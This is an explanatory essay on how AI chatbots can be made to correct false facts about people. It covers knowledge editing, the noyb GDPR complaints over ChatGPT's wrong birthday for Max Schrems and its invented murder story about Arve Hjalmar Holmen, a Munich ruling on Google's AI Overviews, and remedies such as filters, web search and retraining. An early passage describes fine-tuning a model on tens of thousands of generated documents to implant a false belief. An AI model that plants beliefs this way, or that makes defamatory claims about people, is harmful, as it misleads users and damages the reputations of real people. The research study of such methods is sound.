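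In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues found that a model trained on "A is B" often does not learn that B is A. For example, a model trained on the invented fact that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies" could not say who composed it. Likewise, a model that learns to answer "Lyon" when asked for France's capital might not answer "France" when asked which country has Lyon as its capital. Models can usually reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so the difficulty lies in what they learn from training.

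StableEdit only partly solves the problem of carrying an edit through to related facts. After 20,000 edits, a Mistral model gave the new answer 79% of the time, and 73% when the question was reworded. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, it scored 37%, compared with 30% for a version whose edits had almost no effect.

Training on many documents about a fact works better. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated a false claim as true, then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven and took it into account when it estimated a bakery's maintenance costs. Models trained this way usually defended such claims when another model argued against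 them. AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly all the same tests.

The method was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe in a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could still recognise it as false when asked to criticise a text. Training a model to believe that France's capital is Lyon would probably be similarly difficult, while changing its belief about an obscure person's birthday should be easier.

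Training on the documents can also have side effects. The researchers had to mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages to stop the model from bringing up the new claim in unrelated conversations. Training on 80,000 documents is a lot of work to correct one birthday. A company can instead leave the model's weights unchanged and either filter the answer or have the chatbot search for the date.

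## A wrong date of birth in ChatGPT: the noyb complaints and how companies correct outputs

ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for Max Schrems, a well-known Austrian privacy campaigner. He asked OpenAI to correct or erase it. OpenAI refused, and on 29 April 2024 noyb, the Vienna privacy group that Schrems founded, complained to the Austrian data protection authority. The group's announcement, *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), describes the complainant only as a public figure, but Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him.

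According to noyb, OpenAI said correcting the date was impossible. The company could block information on prompts such as those containing Schrems's name, but this would hide everything about him, not just his birthday. Noyb says OpenAI also argued that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research".

### Accuracy and rectification in EU law

The complaint relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies throughout the EU and in Norway. Article 5(1)(d) requires organisations to keep the personal data they process accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Article 16, the right to rectification, lets people make an organisation correct false data about them. Article 15 lets them ask what data it holds on them and where the data came from. noyb says OpenAI did not answer such a request properly either.

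Article 5 limits the duty of accuracy to taking "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data, given the purpose for which the organisation uses it. Whether a company complies therefore depends largely on what it can reasonably do about one date in a language model. noyb argues that a system that cannot produce accurate results about individuals should not generate data about them.

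These rules work well for databases. A bank that has a customer's birthday wrong can find the record and overwrite it, but a language model has no such record for Schrems. It may have learned a wrong date from its training text, or learned no date and be guessing. Asking for his birthday several times would help show which, because guesses tend to vary.

The distinction matters because noyb also objects to blocking. It argues that the GDPR covers data inside a system as well as data that users see, so false data still breaks the law when hidden. That argument is fairly strong if the model has learned a particular wrong date. If the model generates a date without having learned one for that person, it contains no false date to erase, although each wrong answer is still a false statement about a real person.

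### The false murder story

The second complaint concerns a far more harmful error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*. The story was false, but it correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. Holmen feared that people would believe it, and his complaint, quoted by Fortune (2025), mentions the harm it could do if it "leaked in his community".

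Nobody has explained where the story came from. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* compares it with an earlier case in which ChatGPT called a court reporter a criminal, apparently because it mixed him up with the cases he had covered. Holmen had no such connection to a crime.

noyb (2025) filed his complaint with the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025. By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web when users asked who someone was, and it no longer told the murder story. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the group welcomes this but warns that the false information may remain in the model, and that Holmen cannot be sure it is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, and suggested a fine. It also rejected OpenAI's practice of warning users that ChatGPT can make mistakes,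 arguing that a disclaimer does not remove a legal duty.

Regulators have been slow to act on either complaint. In May 2024 the Austrian authority tried to get Schrems and OpenAI to settle, and said it would otherwise send the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main establishment. OpenAI answered Schrems's request for his data that June, but noyb thought the answer was incomplete. The case reached a complaint-handling unit of the Irish Data Protection Commission in January 2025. About 19 months after the original filing, the case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending.

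The Irish commission has also taken the lead on Holmen's complaint. In November 2026 noyb listed that case as pending too, and the latest entry in its log was an update from the commission in June 2025.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

While those complaints were pending, a German court ruled on whether a company is responsible for false statements its AI makes. Two Munich publishing companies had taken Google to court over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's search engine puts above its list of links. In January 2026, someone searched for the name of the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It accused the publishers of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions and linked them to unrelated companies.

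On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction that forbids Google from repeating most of these claims (LG München I, 2026). Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, as a search engine does. German law makes search engines responsible for linked pages only after someone tells them about an obvious violation. The court held that this protection does not cover the overviews, because they answer the user's question in their own words and structure. Some of the claims also did not appear in any of the linked pages. The first source, a law firm's article about a different business, never mentioned the publishers.

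Google also argued that readers could follow the links and check. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could discover the truth. It added that overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. The court also noted that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so the ruling leaves open whether a warning like ChatGPT's would make a difference.

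By the time of the ruling, Google's overviews for the same search warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google argued that there was no longer any danger of repetition. The court disagreed, because Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty attached and because its algorithms might produce the old claims again. A few correct answers are therefore weak evidence that an error has been permanently fixed.

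The publishers won only part of their case. The court rejected their request about an alleged link with a debt collector because such a link is not damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. The court also refused to ban a claim that the overviews had not made.

The court accepted that Google can in principle rely on freedom of opinion, but gave that freedom little weight here because an algorithm had produced the opinions and they rested on false facts. Security Management therefore overstates the ruling when it reports that the court denied free speech protection to AI statements. The article also reports that Google intends to appeal, so the ruling was not yet final in June.

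The case does not decide what OpenAI owes Schrems. The claimants were companies, and the GDPR protects only natural persons, so the court relied instead on a German right that protects a company's reputation. A wrong date of birth rarely damages anyone's reputation. The order also concerns only what Google's users see, so a reliable filter would apparently satisfy it, but noyb argues that a filter does not satisfy the GDPR.

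### Blocking a name or a topic

An output filter is a separate program that blocks requests or answers that match a rule. It doesn't require retraining the model and can take effect at once. The model stays the same, so the wrong birthday can reappear wherever the filter fails or is missing.

A rule that covers only the birthday is hard to write. If the model is guessing and the developer blocks one wrong date for Schrems, the model can still give 363 others. Blocking every date in answers about him would also remove the year he founded noyb. Blocking his name would stop all false dates that appear with it, but would also hide every true statement that names him and any statement about someone else called Max Schrems. Users could still get round that block by asking when the founder of noyb was born.

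A second language model could do better by checking whether an answer gives a birthday for this person, however the user phrases the question. The check would make every answer slower and more expensive, and the second model would sometimes be wrong. Still, hiding everything about a person is probably not the only way to hide one date. OpenAI's reported reply may describe the filters it had in 2024 rather than a permanent limit.

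A complete block would have been a reasonable emergency measure for Holmen, since very few people need a chatbot's account of him, but for a politician it would remove information that voters want.

### Adding an instruction

A developer can also add a note with the correct date to the system prompt. The model could then probably work out Schrems's age too, because models generally reason better with facts in the prompt than with facts edited into their weights. If the developer removes the note, the model goes back to its old answer.

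One note adds little text, but the total grows with the number of people. If each correction took 20 tokens, corrections for a million people would take 20 million, far too many for a model to read before every reply. The program would have to store them elsewhere and add only the note about the person in question, in effect searching a private database.

Such a database creates its own privacy problem, because the company must collect and store real birthdays to correct false ones. Instructing the model never to state a particular person's birthday avoids this and leaves the rest of the answer intact. But models do not always follow instructions, so an instruction would be less dependable than a filter.

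### Searching the web

A chatbot with web search sends a query to a search engine, adds text from some results to its prompt and uses that text to write an answer. For a public figure like Schrems, whose birthday is easy to find, this can correct the answer for everyone who asks, without anyone writing a note about him. Search also helped Holmen, because real pages about him replaced the invented story. The model's weights do not change, so the false answer may come back if the chatbot does not search or finds nothing useful.

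Each search takes time and computing power, and the answer can be no more reliable than the page it comes from. The model can also use the page incorrectly. The overviews in the Munich case had sources but still attributed one company's conduct to another. Similarly, a chatbot searching for Max Schrems's date of birth could give that of another person with the same name.

Search works very well on short factual questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. An estimated 3% of those questions are faulty, so there is little room for improvement. Search also does better in OpenAI's own tests on longer answers. The highest error rate is 37.7% in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and 5.7% in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, although the chart without browsing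 includes two more models.

Specialist questions are much harder. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford ran the 2025 test in which legal research tools hallucinated despite searching real documents. Fan and colleagues reused 200 of its questions in HalluHard, which has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers.

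Outside programming, the model has to cite a source for its factual claims. An automatic judge then finds the source, reads its full text where possible, and checks two things:

- whether the source exists and the model has cited it correctly
- whether the source supports the claim

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. In programming, a whole answer counts as a hallucination if it uses software packages or functions that do not exist. The table gives the rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search.

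| Model | Web search | Law, % | Research, % | Medicine, % | Programming, % | Average, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | No | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Yes | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search reduced the average hallucination rate for both models, and halved it for Opus 4.5. The rate rose in only two cases, GPT-5.2 in law and Opus 4.5 in programming, by about two and three percentage points.

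Search did far more to prevent invented sources than to prevent unsupported claims. With search, bad references on the research questions fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5, but 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus 4.5's still lacked support in the source. One likely reason is that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. Opus 4.5 also cited more encyclopedias, whose text is easier to read.

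For a birthday, a bad reference would be a link to a biography that does not exist, and an unsupported claim would be a date linked to a real biography that gives another date or none. The second error is more deceptive, because a reader who clicks the link finds a real page about the right person and may not look for the date.

These percentages can include true statements. If a model gives Schrems's correct birthday but cites a page that doesn't mention it, HalluHard counts a hallucination. On a sample of about 120 claims, the automatic judge agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time about references, but only 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since the test, and Fan and colleagues found that more capable models generally hallucinated less.

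Errors also carried over within conversations. Outside programming, hallucinations became more common in later answers, and 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared. So even if a search finds the correct birthday halfway through a conversation, the model may still repeat the wrong date from earlier.

Web search cannot supply a private person's date of birth if no web page lists it. At best, the empty search results lead the model to respond that it found nothing.

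### Retraining the model

Of the four remedies, only retraining changes the model itself, so it could make ChatGPT give Schrems's real birthday even when search is off. But training on one fact can make other answers worse, and a developer would need to check for that after every correction. Retraining and checking separately for each complaint would be expensive, so a company would probably collect many corrections and train on them together.

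Training a new model from scratch costs far more and still would not guarantee the result noyb wants. If the old model learned the wrong date from a web page, the developer could remove that page before retraining. If the date was a guess, there is no page to remove, and a new model trained on similar text might guess wrong again. The same problem applies to the false story about Holmen, because no document accusing him of murder is known to exist.

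Training a model to decline when it lacks a person's date of birth is often better than teaching it each date. noyb complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong birthday "instead of telling users that it doesn’t have the necessary data", which suggests that an "I don't know" would have met much of the objection. One round of such training could protect many people without the company needing to know anyone's birthday. But the model may also decline to give some dates it would have got right.

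This caution may be hardest to train for people who are slightly known. In a separate experiment without long answers, Fan and colleagues asked models about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models declined more often on the invented items and were more likely to make up answers about the obscure ones, perhaps because those had left a few traces in their training data. Someone who appears on a few web pages, none of which gives a birthday, is in much the same position.
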